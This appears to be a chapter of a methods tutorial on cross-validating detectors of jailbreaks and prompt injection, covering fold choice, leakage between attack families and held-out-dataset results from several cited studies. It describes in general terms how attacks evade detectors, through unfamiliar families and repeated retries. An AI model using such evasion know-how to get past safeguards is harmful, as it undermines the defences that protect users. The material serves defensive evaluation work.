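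Ten-fold cross-validation tests ten detectors, but the team will deploy an eleventh, fitted to all 120 prompts. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, explain that cross-validation evaluates a learning method by estimating the average performance of the models that the method produces from training sets of a given size. So the 20% is an estimate of the average evasion rate of detectors fitted to 54 attacks and 54 harmless prompts, drawn at random from the same populations. The deployed detector may be better or worse than that average, depending on which attacks the team happened to collect, and the team would need new attacks to test it.

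### What smaller training sets cost

Detectors usually improve with more training data, so those fitted to 54 attacks should miss slightly more than the one fitted to all 60. Suppose that detectors fitted to n attacks have an average evasion rate of a + b/n. Here a is the rate with unlimited data, and b controls how much the detector gains from more attacks. K-fold cross-validation fits each detector to n(k − 1)/k attacks, so its average result is

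a + b / ( n(k − 1)/k ) = a + (b/n) × k/(k − 1).

The detector fitted to all n attacks has an average evasion rate of a + b/n. Subtracting this gives the bias:

bias = (b/n) × ( k/(k − 1) − 1 ) = (b/n) / (k − 1).

Suppose a is 15% and b is 3. With 60 attacks, b/n is 0.05, so the deployed detector's evasion rate is 20% on average. The standard error of a 20% rate from 60 independent attacks is 5.2 points. The last column of the table combines this standard error with the bias by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

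| k | Attacks in each training set | Average estimate | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 25.0% | 5.00 points | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 48 | 21.3% | 1.25 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 54 | 20.6% | 0.56 points | 5.2 points |
| 60 (leave-one-out) | 59 | 20.1% | 0.08 points | 5.2 points |

The bias is about as large as the standard error with two folds, but it hardly affects the total error with five or more. Moving from ten folds to leave-one-out removes half a point of bias from an estimate that is typically off by five points. The bias also makes the detector look slightly worse than it is, which is the safer direction for a defence.

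The bias grows as the number of attacks falls. With 15 attacks and the same learning curve, b/n is 0.20, and five-fold cross-validation overstates the evasion rate by 5 points. The standard error is about 12 points, so the bias is still the smaller problem but no longer negligible.

A real team doesn't know b. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the size of the bias depends on where the method is on its learning curve, and expect it to be larger when the sample is small or one class is rare. They also note that a few methods, such as nearest neighbours, don't reliably improve with more data. The team can roughly estimate b by running cross-validation with both two and ten folds. If the formula holds, the two results differ by (b/n) × (1 − 1/9) on average. In the example the difference is 4.4 points, which gives b/n = 0.05. Each result should be averaged over many random splits, because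 chance variation in a single split could hide a difference this small.

### The argument over variance

The argument against leave-one-out is that its detectors are nearly identical. Any two detectors tested on attacks share 58 of their 59 training attacks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The average of correlated results varies more than the average of independent ones, which is also why clusters of attacks widened the intervals in the previous section.

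This view comes from both experiments and textbooks. Raschka cites Kohavi's 1995 experiments on real datasets, which found a large variance for leave-one-out and suggested that ten folds offer the best trade-off between bias and variance. The 2009 edition of the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman explains the high variance by the similarity of the training sets. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) cites the 2001 edition for what it calls the "high variance problem" of large k. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, still lists leave-one-out as a method that can have high variance because its predictions are strongly coupled.

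Some textbooks give a different reason, that each test set contains only one item. Raschka replies that this describes the variation between folds, which is a poor guide to the variance of the overall estimate. A single attack either gets through or doesn't, so each leave-one-out result is 0 or 1, but the final rate averages all 60 attack outcomes, as it would for any other k.

Mathematical results give the textbook view less support. Burman (1989) expanded the variance of bias-corrected, repeated k-fold cross-validation in powers of 1/n. The number of repetitions appears only in the 1/n² term, so repeating the procedure with new random folds has little effect on the variance in large samples. Austern and Zhou (2020) found that, for sufficiently stable methods, the variance in large samples doesn't depend on k.

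#### Each attack has two roles

The preprint *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives the most detailed argument against the textbook view. Its argument starts from the fact that each attack influences the estimate in two ways. An attack counts directly as a hit or a miss for the detector when the team holds it out, and it changes the detectors tested on other attacks when it is in a training set.

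In k-fold cross-validation, the team holds out every attack once and trains on it k − 1 times. All attacks therefore have the same weight, 1/n, in both roles. Apart from smaller terms, this gives

estimate − target = (1/n) × Σ (Vᵢ + Tᵢ).

Vᵢ is how much more likely attack i is than an average attack to evade a detector. Tᵢ is the effect of training on attack i on a detector's expected evasion rate, multiplied by the size of the training set. The main part of the variance is then

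( var(V) + var(T) + 2 cov(V, T) ) / n,

and k does not appear in it. (This applies directly to an evasion rate if all the detectors use the same harmless prompts for training, so that only the attacks vary.)

Leave-one-out correlates attacks' results because its detectors' training sets overlap more, as the textbook argument says. Using fewer folds also correlates results, because more pairs of attacks face the same detector. In O'Connell and Speiser's formula, the covariance from shared training data is proportional to the number of training attacks two detectors share, divided by the square of the training-set size. With 60 attacks, the two effects almost exactly offset each other.

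| k | Pairs of attacks that face the same detector | Training attacks shared by the detectors of other pairs | Average of shared attacks / (training-set size)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 0 of 30 | 0.0164 |
| 5 | 19% | 36 of 48 | 0.0166 |
| 10 | 8% | 48 of 54 | 0.0166 |
| 60 | 0% | 58 of 59 | 0.0167 |

With two folds, about half the pairs share all their training data and the other half share none. With leave-one-out, every pair shares nearly all of it. The last column differs slightly between rows because it leaves out the covariance of each attack with itself. Including it makes the average 1/60 in every row.

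#### Noise from dealing the folds

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance into two parts. Sampling variance comes from which attacks the team collected. Split noise comes from how it happened to deal them into folds. If the team deals the folds R times and averages the results,

variance = sampling variance + (split noise of one deal) / R.

Leave-one-out has no split noise because there is only one possible split. K-fold has some because two attacks may share a fold in one random split and not in another, but it can be small. Take a simple model that predicts the average of its training outcomes and is scored by squared error. For 60 yes-or-no outcomes with a 25% chance of "yes", the split noise from one random split is approximately 22.5% of the main variance for two folds, 3.2% for five and 1.2% for ten.

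Testing on repeated random splits gives a noisier estimate than ten-fold cross-validation. If a team makes ten random splits, each with 90% of the attacks for training and 10% for testing, it leaves about 35% of the attacks untested and tests some of the others several times. The part of the variance that comes from testing is 1.9 times as large as with ten-fold cross-validation, although both procedures fit ten detectors on training sets of the same size.

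Leave-one-out has no split noise, so k-fold can have lower total variance only if its sampling variance is lower. O'Connell and Speiser argue that this is unusual, because sampling variance normally falls or stays level as training sets grow. They conclude that leave-one-out generally has the lowest variance of any k-fold scheme, despite its reputation for high variance. Under a further condition, which their simplest example meets, a team limited to a fixed number of fits is better off using them for one run with many folds than for several runs with fewer.

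These results require independent observations and a fitting method that ignores their order. For k to drop out of the main variance, effects that depend on particular combinations of attacks must contribute little to it, and each detector must depend only on its own training set. The claim that leave-one-out has the lowest variance also requires that sampling variance doesn't rise with training size. O'Connell and Speiser construct an exception, a model that always predicts the halfway point between the training average and 0.75. The model's sampling variance rises with training size if the true average is between 0.42 and 0.5.

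The formulas were checked on up to 100,000 simulated datasets of 250, 500 or 1,000 observations. In 51 combinations of metric, procedure and sample size, the measured variance was between 0.8% below and 6% above the prediction. With 250 observations, the variance of both squared-error metrics fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. But the formula without k was off by up to 23% in some cases, so the independence from k is only approximate, and the approximation may be worse with 60 attacks. The simulations used only one method, a smoother that averages nearby outcomes and changes little when the data change. A detector built by fine-tuning a language model may behave differently.

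### When unstable fitting favours fewer folds

Some fitting methods can change their output completely when one prompt leaves the training set. Suppose we label each of 60 prompts as an attack or as harmless by flipping a coin, and a detector gives every prompt whichever label is more common in its training set. Its true error rate is 50%.

Leave-one-out usually gives a reasonable estimate of the detector's error rate, but it fails when there are exactly 30 prompts of each kind. Holding out an attack leaves 29 attacks and 30 harmless prompts, so the detector labels the held-out attack harmless. Likewise, it labels a held-out harmless prompt an attack. Every prediction is therefore wrong, and the estimated error rate is 100%. Such ties occur in about 10% of datasets.

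For every k, the estimates average 50% over many datasets, but their standard deviations are very different:

| k | Standard deviation of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 9.9 points |
| 60 (leave-one-out) | 17.3 points |

The textbook advice is right here, and it doesn't contradict O'Connell and Speiser, because the majority rule violates their conditions. The rule's sampling variance rises sharply as the training set approaches the size of the full dataset, since a tie in the full dataset then decides every prediction.

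Researchers often analyse cross-validation through stability, meaning how little a method's output changes when some of its training data change. *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2017) derives a bound, based on the method's stability and k, on how far the k-fold estimate is likely to be from the true error. But such bounds may not show which k is best. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) notes that the majority rule becomes less stable as the number of folds falls, because removing a larger fold can overturn a larger lead. In the example above, however, fewer folds give the less variable estimate.

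Like the majority rule, real detectors can be unstable. MTK, the jailbreak detector discussed earlier, went from missing most of a set of attacks to catching all of them after a small change in its threshold. If a team's fitting procedure puts the threshold close to such a jump, removing one training prompt could change the verdict on hundreds of attacks. To check for this, the team can run its leave-one-out detectors on the same set of new prompts and count how often they disagree. If they disagree often, using ten folds and repeating the procedure over several random splits is safer than leave-one-out.

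### How removing one prompt tilts the training set

Ties are fairly rare with coin-flip labels, but many teams deliberately collect equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, so their datasets are always tied. For these teams, the failure of leave-one-out in the majority example is a bias that occurs every time.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) study a general form of this problem in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. If the team holds out an attack, the training set contains a slightly smaller share of attacks than if it holds out a harmless prompt. With N prompts in total, the difference is 1/(N − 1). Many fitting methods pull their scores towards the average label in the training set, so they give held-out attacks slightly lower scores, and held-out harmless prompts slightly higher scores, than they otherwise would.

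Suppose a dataset has three attacks and three harmless prompts. The detector has learned nothing from the text, so it gives every prompt a score equal to the share of attacks in its training set.

| Held-out prompt | Training set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three attacks | 2 attacks, 3 harmless | 0.40 |
| Any of the three harmless prompts | 3 attacks, 2 harmless | 0.60 |

Teams often summarize a detector's scores with the AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. A useless detector should have an AUC of 0.5, but here the AUC is 0 because every attack scores lower than every harmless prompt. A larger dataset doesn't fix this. With 60 attacks and 60 harmless prompts, the attacks score 0.496 and the harmless prompts score 0.504, and the AUC is still 0 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

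Real fitting methods are less extreme, but some are badly affected. Austin and colleagues generated random data with nothing to learn, so a fair test would give an average AUC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, the average was 0.23 for logistic regression, a standard method that weights each feature, and 0.48 for both random forests and nearest neighbours. Logistic regression did worst because its scores stayed closest to the training average.

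The bias matters much less when the detector's features are strongly predictive. In four published medical analyses, correcting it raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021. On 49 public datasets, the median AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81, with larger gains on harder tasks. An evasion rate at a fixed threshold is also less sensitive to the bias than the AUC is, if few attacks score close to the threshold.

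The proposed remedy is to rebalance the training set. Whenever the team holds out a prompt, it also removes one random prompt of the opposite kind, so each fit loses one more training prompt. In the tiny example, every training set then has two attacks and two harmless prompts, every score is 0.5, and so is the AUC. On the random data, logistic regression's average AUC with rebalancing was not significantly different from 0.5.

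Stratification also works if every fold has exactly the same mix of attacks and harmless prompts, as in ten folds of six attacks and six harmless prompts each. Austin and colleagues found that approximate stratification is not enough. They held out five items at a time from random data in which one class made up 10% of the total, so an exact match was impossible, and the AUCs remained below 0.45.

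#### Why the AUC needs its own rule

Leave-one-out has to pool scores from different detectors to calculate an AUC, because each detector scores only one prompt. K-fold can avoid pooling by calculating an AUC within each fold and averaging the results, but it then compares only attacks and harmless prompts that share a fold. With 60 of each, ten folds compare 360 of the 3,600 possible pairs, and five folds compare 720.

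O'Connell and Speiser show that the missing pairs add split noise that grows with k, so an intermediate k can be best for the AUC even when leave-one-out is best for an evasion rate. In their simulations, the AUC varied less with five folds than with ten at every sample size. They recommend paired k-fold, which divides attacks and harmless prompts into folds separately and holds out every combination of an attack fold and a harmless fold. With five folds of each, the team fits 25 detectors and compares all 3,600 pairs, scoring both members of each pair with the same detector.

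### Practical choices for a small dataset

Ten folds are a sensible default for estimating an evasion rate from 60 attacks. If each fit takes hours, five folds are reasonable, since they add only about 0.7 points of bias in the example above. Leave-one-out is a good choice if the fitting method is stable, particularly with very few attacks. With the 15 attacks discussed earlier, it reduces the bias from 5 points to 1.4.

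A team with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts can get most of the benefit of leave-one-out by holding out one of each at a time. With 60 of each, this takes 60 fits instead of 120. Every training set contains 59 attacks and 59 harmless prompts, so the classes stay balanced and distributional bias doesn't arise. For other mixes, the team should choose a k that divides both counts, such as ten for 60 attacks and 600 harmless prompts. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise keeping k small enough that each fold can have roughly the same class mix as the full dataset.

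With ten folds, it is worth repeating the random assignment of prompts to folds several times and averaging the results. Averaging ten repeats removes 90% of the variance caused by the random assignment but none of the sampling variance, so the error bar for the evasion rate needs a separate method and can't be taken from the spread between repeats. A large spread does suggest that the fitting method may be unstable. Repetition also doesn't correct for related attacks, because variants of one template can be in both the training and test sets of every split.

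#### Keeping the tuning inside the folds

Any step that learns from the data has to be repeated in each fold, using only that fold's training prompts. This includes choosing the threshold, selecting features and deciding which kind of detector to use. Otherwise the held-out attacks influence the detector they are supposed to test.

Suppose the team tries 20 settings, each with a true evasion rate of 20%, and their results on the 60 attacks are unrelated. The best setting will have an estimated evasion rate of about 11% on average, just by luck. In practice the error is usually smaller, because the settings all face the same attacks and their results are therefore related. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite an earlier study of real datasets in which tuning often inflated the AUC by 5 to 10 percentage points when there were fewer than 100 samples.

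Distributional bias can also distort the choice of regularization strength, the setting in many methods that limits how strongly the detector adapts to its training data. Stronger regularization pulls scores closer to the training average, so leave-one-out unfairly lowers the AUC of more heavily regularized detectors. Austin and colleagues found that this can lead teams to select detectors with too little regularization.

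Nested cross-validation avoids reusing the test attacks to choose settings. The team sets aside one outer fold, then runs a separate cross-validation on the remaining prompts to choose the best setting. It fits a detector with that setting to all the remaining prompts and tests it on the outer fold. It repeats this for every outer fold and may choose a different setting each time. The result estimates the performance of the complete procedure, including the tuning.

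The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the number of fits. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the team needs 10 × (5 × 20 + 1), or 1,010 fits. Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a method that needs only an ordinary cross-validation of each setting, or 200 fits with ten folds. The team keeps every held-out prediction and draws prompts at random with replacement. It picks the setting that does best on the drawn prompts and scores that setting on the prompts it didn't draw. Averaging the scores from a few hundred such rounds corrects for the part of the winning setting's score that is due to luck. In their experiments, the correction was about as accurate as nested cross-validation.

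With either method, the team then tunes once more on all 120 prompts and deploys the resulting detector. The team should report the nested or corrected estimate of the evasion rate, because the winning setting's own cross-validation estimate is likely to be too low.

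## Holding out whole families, testers and datasets

The comparison of k-fold and leave-one-out assumed that attacks are independent. But the 60 attacks in the running example come from 12 families of five variants each, which causes an error in cross-validation that changing k can't fix.

Suppose the team trains a detector on these attacks. The detector flags every attack from a family in its training set and 40% of attacks from other families. The team wants to know how often attacks from new families will evade the detector, and the correct answer is 60%.

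Leave-one-out gives an evasion rate of 0%, as it did for the template-matching detector in the first section. With random folds, the detector can miss a held-out attack only if the other four variants from its family happen to be in the same fold. With five folds of 12 attacks, the four variants must take four of the 11 other places in that fold, out of 59 places in all. The chance of this is

(11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (59 × 58 × 57 × 56) = 0.07%.

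The detector misses 60% of such attacks, so the average estimate is 0.04%.

| Procedure | Chance that training lacks the held-out attack's family | Average estimated evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% |
| Random 10-fold | 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Random 5-fold | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Random 2-fold | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| Whole families held out | 100% | 60% |

This error is called leakage, because information about the test attacks gets into the training set through their near-copies. Grouped cross-validation prevents it by keeping all attacks from the same family in one fold.

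### Why more folds and more rows don't help

With k random folds and families of m variants, the chance that the training set has no variants from the held-out attack's family is roughly (1/k)ᵐ⁻¹. This chance shrinks quickly as k grows, because a larger training set is more likely to include a variant from each family. When attacks are independent, more folds reduce the small bias from training on less data, but here they move the estimate closer to 0%, which is 60 points too low.

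The estimate also looks very stable, because more than 99 in 100 random five-fold splits give exactly 0%. Repeating the split would therefore falsely reassure the team. Baygin and colleagues warn of the same problem in medical data when one patient's recordings fall on both sides of the split.

Collecting more variants makes the leakage worse. If the testers write ten variants per family instead of five, the average estimate from two random folds falls from 3.1% to 0.08%. Collecting more families doesn't fix the leakage, because each attack still has close relatives. With 24 families of five, each attack has four, and two random folds give 3.4%. The extra families help only when the folds are grouped.

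Leakage can also lead the team to choose the wrong detector. Suppose a second detector relies less on matching templates and misses 10% of attacks from known families and 35% from new ones. Leave-one-out gives miss rates of 0% for the first detector and 10% for the second, so the team picks the first. Holding out whole families gives 60% and 35%, so the team would pick the second.

### Detectors tested on unseen datasets

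In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect on public data. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. Fomin tested them with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and then by holding out one whole dataset at a time, after merging two closely related datasets.

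| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, random 5-fold | AUC, whole datasets held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.)

A smaller training set can't explain these gaps, because five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the prompts, while holding out even the largest dataset leaves 86%. An ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem. The Llama probe's AUC was 0.997 on the official test prompts that come with six of the datasets, which were new but came from the same sources as the training data. On each of the six, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points higher on the official test prompts than when the whole dataset was held out.

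#### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

After the merge, six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe can therefore classify many prompts correctly by recognizing which dataset they came from. For example, a prompt formatted like a message from the Enron email archive is always harmless in this benchmark.

Fomin checked whether the activations contain enough information for this by training a separate classifier to name each prompt's dataset. The classifier was right for 89.1% of prompts using the raw activations, and for 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right for about 14%. Other teams that pool public datasets can run the same test with little effort.

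Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. In the five datasets with a substantial mix of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average when Fomin held out the whole dataset.

The distributional bias described in the previous section could in principle explain part of the gap. Holding out 10,000 attacks lowers the share of attacks in the training set from 47% to 41%, which tends to lower the scores of the held-out attacks. But Fomin's main probe gives attacks and harmless prompts equal total weight in every fit, which should remove most of this effect.

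The cause of the gap is less clear. Fomin removed one dataset at a time and counted an autoencoder feature as a shortcut if any removal cut its weight in the probe by more than half. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts. But deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

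#### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin also tried seven ways to make the probes generalize better:

- training the probe so that another classifier can't tell which dataset a prompt came from
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset
- reweighting prompts by the size of their dataset, in two versions
- reweighting by attack category
- balancing attacks and harmless prompts
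- deleting the shortcut features (on Gemma).

These changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions, whereas removing 16 random ones made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps identify attacks, so it is hard to remove one without losing some of the other. The effect varied a lot between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail-Inject and falling by 34 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs.

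The search for settings wasn't exhaustive, so a better version of one of these methods may still work. Fomin also notes that the held-out result depends on which datasets are in the benchmark. If several datasets use similar methods, holding out one leaves similar ones in training, and the result is too optimistic. If the datasets don't resemble real traffic, the result can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

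#### Smaller drops in AUC can hide large rises in evasion

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, found smaller gaps. They removed duplicates within and across datasets, trained four text classifiers, and tested them on new prompts from the training datasets and on whole datasets kept out of training.

| Classifier | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, unseen datasets | Evasion rate, familiar datasets | Evasion rate, unseen datasets |
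|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.951 | 38% | 60% |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.945 | 8% | 25% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.976 | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 14% | 25% |

The AUC fell by only 2 to 5 points, but the share of attacks that BERT missed tripled. A team that uses grouped folds should therefore check the evasion rate at its chosen threshold as well as the AUC. The unseen datasets contain only 376 attacks from four sources, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

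### Predicting which jailbreaks will work

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes for a different task, predicting from the model's activations whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests. (The paper reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500.) They kept equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

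The probes' accuracy was above 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two when a random 80/20 split included every method in both parts. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Transfer was better only on Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt.

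The random split may also have been easy because success rates varied widely between methods. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model, while the best method on Ministral succeeded more than 90% of the time. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by learning how often each method works and identifying which one was used, but this wouldn't help with a method that wasn't in training.

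All 35 methods use the same 300 requests, so unless the split also separates the requests, the probe will be tested on requests it has already trained on in another form.

### A result with almost no drop

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports a very different result. Their detector, AdvGuard, flags attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. They held out each of four attack families in turn. On average, AdvGuard detected 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family, with no false alarms.

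The most likely explanation is that the four families share the trait that AdvGuard detects. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one if the similarity is high enough, so a run of related queries forms a graph. The classifier in this test uses only the strength and arrangement of the links. All four families send many reworded versions of a query, so a new family may produce graphs much like those of the other families, even if its wording has little in common with theirs.

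The test was also fairly easy in two respects. Nayan and colleagues held out attack families but split the harmless prompts at random, so the harmless test prompts came from the same sources as those in training. The test also seems to have used ready-made graphs, half of them attacks. When the team mixed attack queries into a larger stream of harmless ones, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attacks, even though that test held out no families.

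Four families are too few to establish that the detector works on new families in general. An extraction attack that needs only one or two queries would leave no useful graph, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may evade early detection. Still, the result shows that grouped cross-validation doesn't always give a worse number. A small gap between grouped and ungrouped results is good evidence that a detector relies on something the tested families have in common.

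### Matching the held-out unit to the claim

Which attacks should stay together depends on what will be new when the team uses the detector. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where testing on new patients doesn't support a claim about new hospitals if every hospital also contributed training data.

| Claim | What to hold out | Units in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches new variants of known ideas | Single attacks, or random folds | 60 attacks |
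| It catches new ideas from these testers | Whole families | 12 families |
| It catches attacks by new people | All of a tester's attacks | 4 testers |
| It catches attacks from other sources | Whole datasets | 1 dataset, so no test is possible |

Each row is usually a harder test than the one above it. Suppose the invented detector catches 40% of attacks from new families when its training data includes other attacks by the same tester, but only 20% when it doesn't. Holding out families then gives an evasion rate of 60%, while holding out testers gives 80%. This could easily happen with tester A, whose three families may exploit a single weakness.

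Holding out one dataset can still leave similar data in training. Fomin also held out whole categories of attack on Llama. For plain harmful requests, accuracy was 71% with one dataset held out and 45% with the whole category held out. The benchmark has two datasets of such requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are very similar, so holding out only one left most of the relevant information in training.

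#### When ordinary folds are still valid

Ordinary folds give the right answer if future attacks will be related to the training data in the same way as the held-out attacks. For example, if people will attack the product only by editing the 12 known templates, every future attack will have close relatives in the training data. Leave-one-out reproduces that situation, so 0% is the correct estimate. Ordinary folds are also fine if every family contains a single attack and nothing else links the attacks. Rabinowicz and Rosset's *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) covers the problem more generally.

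Ecologists face the same choice, because neighbouring sites, members of a herd and related species all give similar measurements. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reviewed ecologists' methods and compared them in simulations and case studies. It found that holding out whole blocks of related data was almost always more appropriate than random folds for predicting new data.

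Roberts and colleagues recommend holding out whole blocks even if the model's errors show no correlation. In the running example, the invented detector makes no errors under leave-one-out, so an analyst who looked for families with similar errors would find nothing wrong.

### How to build the folds

The team first groups the attacks into families, using the logs, text similarity and manual reading described earlier. If it is unclear whether two families are distinct, merging them is safer than separating them, because near-copies in different folds cause leakage, while merging usually only reduces precision somewhat.

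Next, the team assigns whole groups to folds. In the running example, the simplest choice is 12 folds, each with one family and five of the 60 harmless prompts. Six folds of two families would save time. If the claim is about new ideas from the same testers, the team should pair families from different testers, so that every training set still includes attacks by all four. If the claim is about new testers, the team uses four folds, each with one tester's 15 attacks.

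When groups differ in size, a common method is to assign them from largest to smallest, putting each in the fold with the fewest attacks so far. The folds may still have different mixes of attacks and harmless prompts, which the team can correct by rebalancing each training set, as in the previous section.

False-alarm rates can also depend on where the harmless prompts come from. Tehabsim and colleagues used a curated set of instructions to set thresholds meant to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. With those thresholds, the detector MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. Random folds of the curated set would not have revealed this increase. A team with harmless prompts from several sources should hold out whole sources, or at least report the false-alarm rate for each.

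*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses a careful version of this design for detecting attacks on AI agents. Each of its seven folds holds out one attack family and the harmless sessions from the same host machines, because a detector could otherwise learn to recognize the machine instead of the attack. The held-out family is also excluded from the examples shown to language-model detectors, since examples in a prompt act as training data. The paper also reports ordinary five-fold cross-validation, but only as an upper bound on performance.

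Every choice made during fitting has to use the same grouping. If the team tunes its detector with an inner cross-validation, the inner folds must also keep families together. Random inner folds would favour settings that memorize templates, as in the choice between two detectors above. The high evasion rate measured on the outer folds would then be correct, but the team could have tuned a better detector.

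#### When families and testers cross

In the running example, holding out a tester also holds out that tester's families, but this isn't true when testers share templates. Suppose four testers each write three attacks from each of the same five templates, for 60 attacks in total. Holding out one tester leaves all five templates in the training data, and holding out one template leaves all four testers in it.

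One option is to put attacks in the same group if they share a template or a tester, either directly or through other attacks. Here that puts all 60 attacks in one group, which makes cross-validation impossible. In real data, a few widely copied templates can have the same effect.

The alternative is to hold out one combination of tester and template at a time. The team tests on the three attacks from that combination and trains only on attacks with a different tester and a different template. The tester's 15 attacks and the template's 12 have three in common, so this removes 24 of the 60 attacks from training and leaves 36. Repeating this for all 20 combinations tests every attack once. Each detector trains on only 60% of the attacks, so the result is likely to be somewhat pessimistic.

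A team that can't do this can run two simpler analyses, one holding out templates and the other holding out testers, and report both. Neither measures performance on attacks where the template and the tester are both new. If detection depends on recognizing both, each analysis will underestimate the evasion rate for such attacks.

### What grouped folds cost

The main drawback of holding out whole groups is lower precision. If the detector tends to catch or miss each new family as a whole, 12 families provide only 12 independent results. With a true evasion rate of 60%, the standard error is then about 14 points, compared with 6 points for 60 independent attacks. With four testers, it would be about 24 points. Holding out whole groups therefore removes the 60-point bias but leaves a high-variance estimate, though the random-fold estimate appeared precise only because it measured an easier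 task.

Very uneven family sizes make this worse. In the earlier example, with 40 variants of one template and 20 unrelated attacks, holding out the large family leaves the detector only 20 attacks to train on, and that one fold contains two thirds of the attacks counted in the overall rate. If the detector misses all 40 variants and five of the other attacks, the evasion rate is 75% by attack (45/60) but 29% by family (6/21). The team should therefore report the large family separately.

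Grouped folds also remove more variety from the training set. Holding out one of four testers leaves 45 attacks from only nine families, while the deployed detector will train on all 12 families, so the estimate is probably a little too high. To see how much of a gap comes from having fewer attacks, the team can compare the result with random four-fold cross-validation, which also trains on 45. Any difference between the two must come from which attacks are missing.

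#### When most attacks will be familiar

The 60% evasion rate applies only to new families, so it is too high as an overall estimate if most attackers will copy known templates. The overall rate is the average of the rates for known and new families, weighted by each group's share of future attacks. If 80% of future attacks use known templates, the invented detector's overall evasion rate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 60%, or 12%. Random folds estimate the rate for known families and grouped folds estimate it for new ones, so it makes sense to run both. The shares have to come from another source, such as logs of real attacks. Without that information, the team should report the two rates separately instead of guessing the shares.

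Averages over families can also hide large differences between them. When Fomin held out whole datasets, the Llama probe detected 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent and 43% of those in HarmBench. The Qwen 3.5 2B probe detected none of the InjecAgent attacks. Listing results by family is therefore more useful than giving the average alone, particularly when there are only 12 families.

A team that adds training examples of a family its detector catches poorly should rerun the whole grouped cross-validation. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the mix of attacks in detectors' reference data and found that better detection of one family could come with worse detection of others.

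Detectors may be confident that an unfamiliar attack is harmless. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released prompt-injection detectors, with thresholds set on the harmless prompts in one dataset. Their miss rates on other kinds of attack ranged from 1% to 97%, and their average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was at least 99%. A team therefore can't rely on sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer to catch new families.

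### Held-out families don't adapt to the defence

Grouped cross-validation can't test a detector against attackers who adapt to it, because even the held-out families were written before the detector existed. A real attacker may send a prompt, see that it was blocked, and rewrite it until it gets through.

An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still evade a detector by trying many times. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks from new families. If an attacker tries 20 unrelated new ideas, the chance that at least one evades the detector is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An attacker who uses the detector's responses to choose the next attempt will usually need fewer tries.

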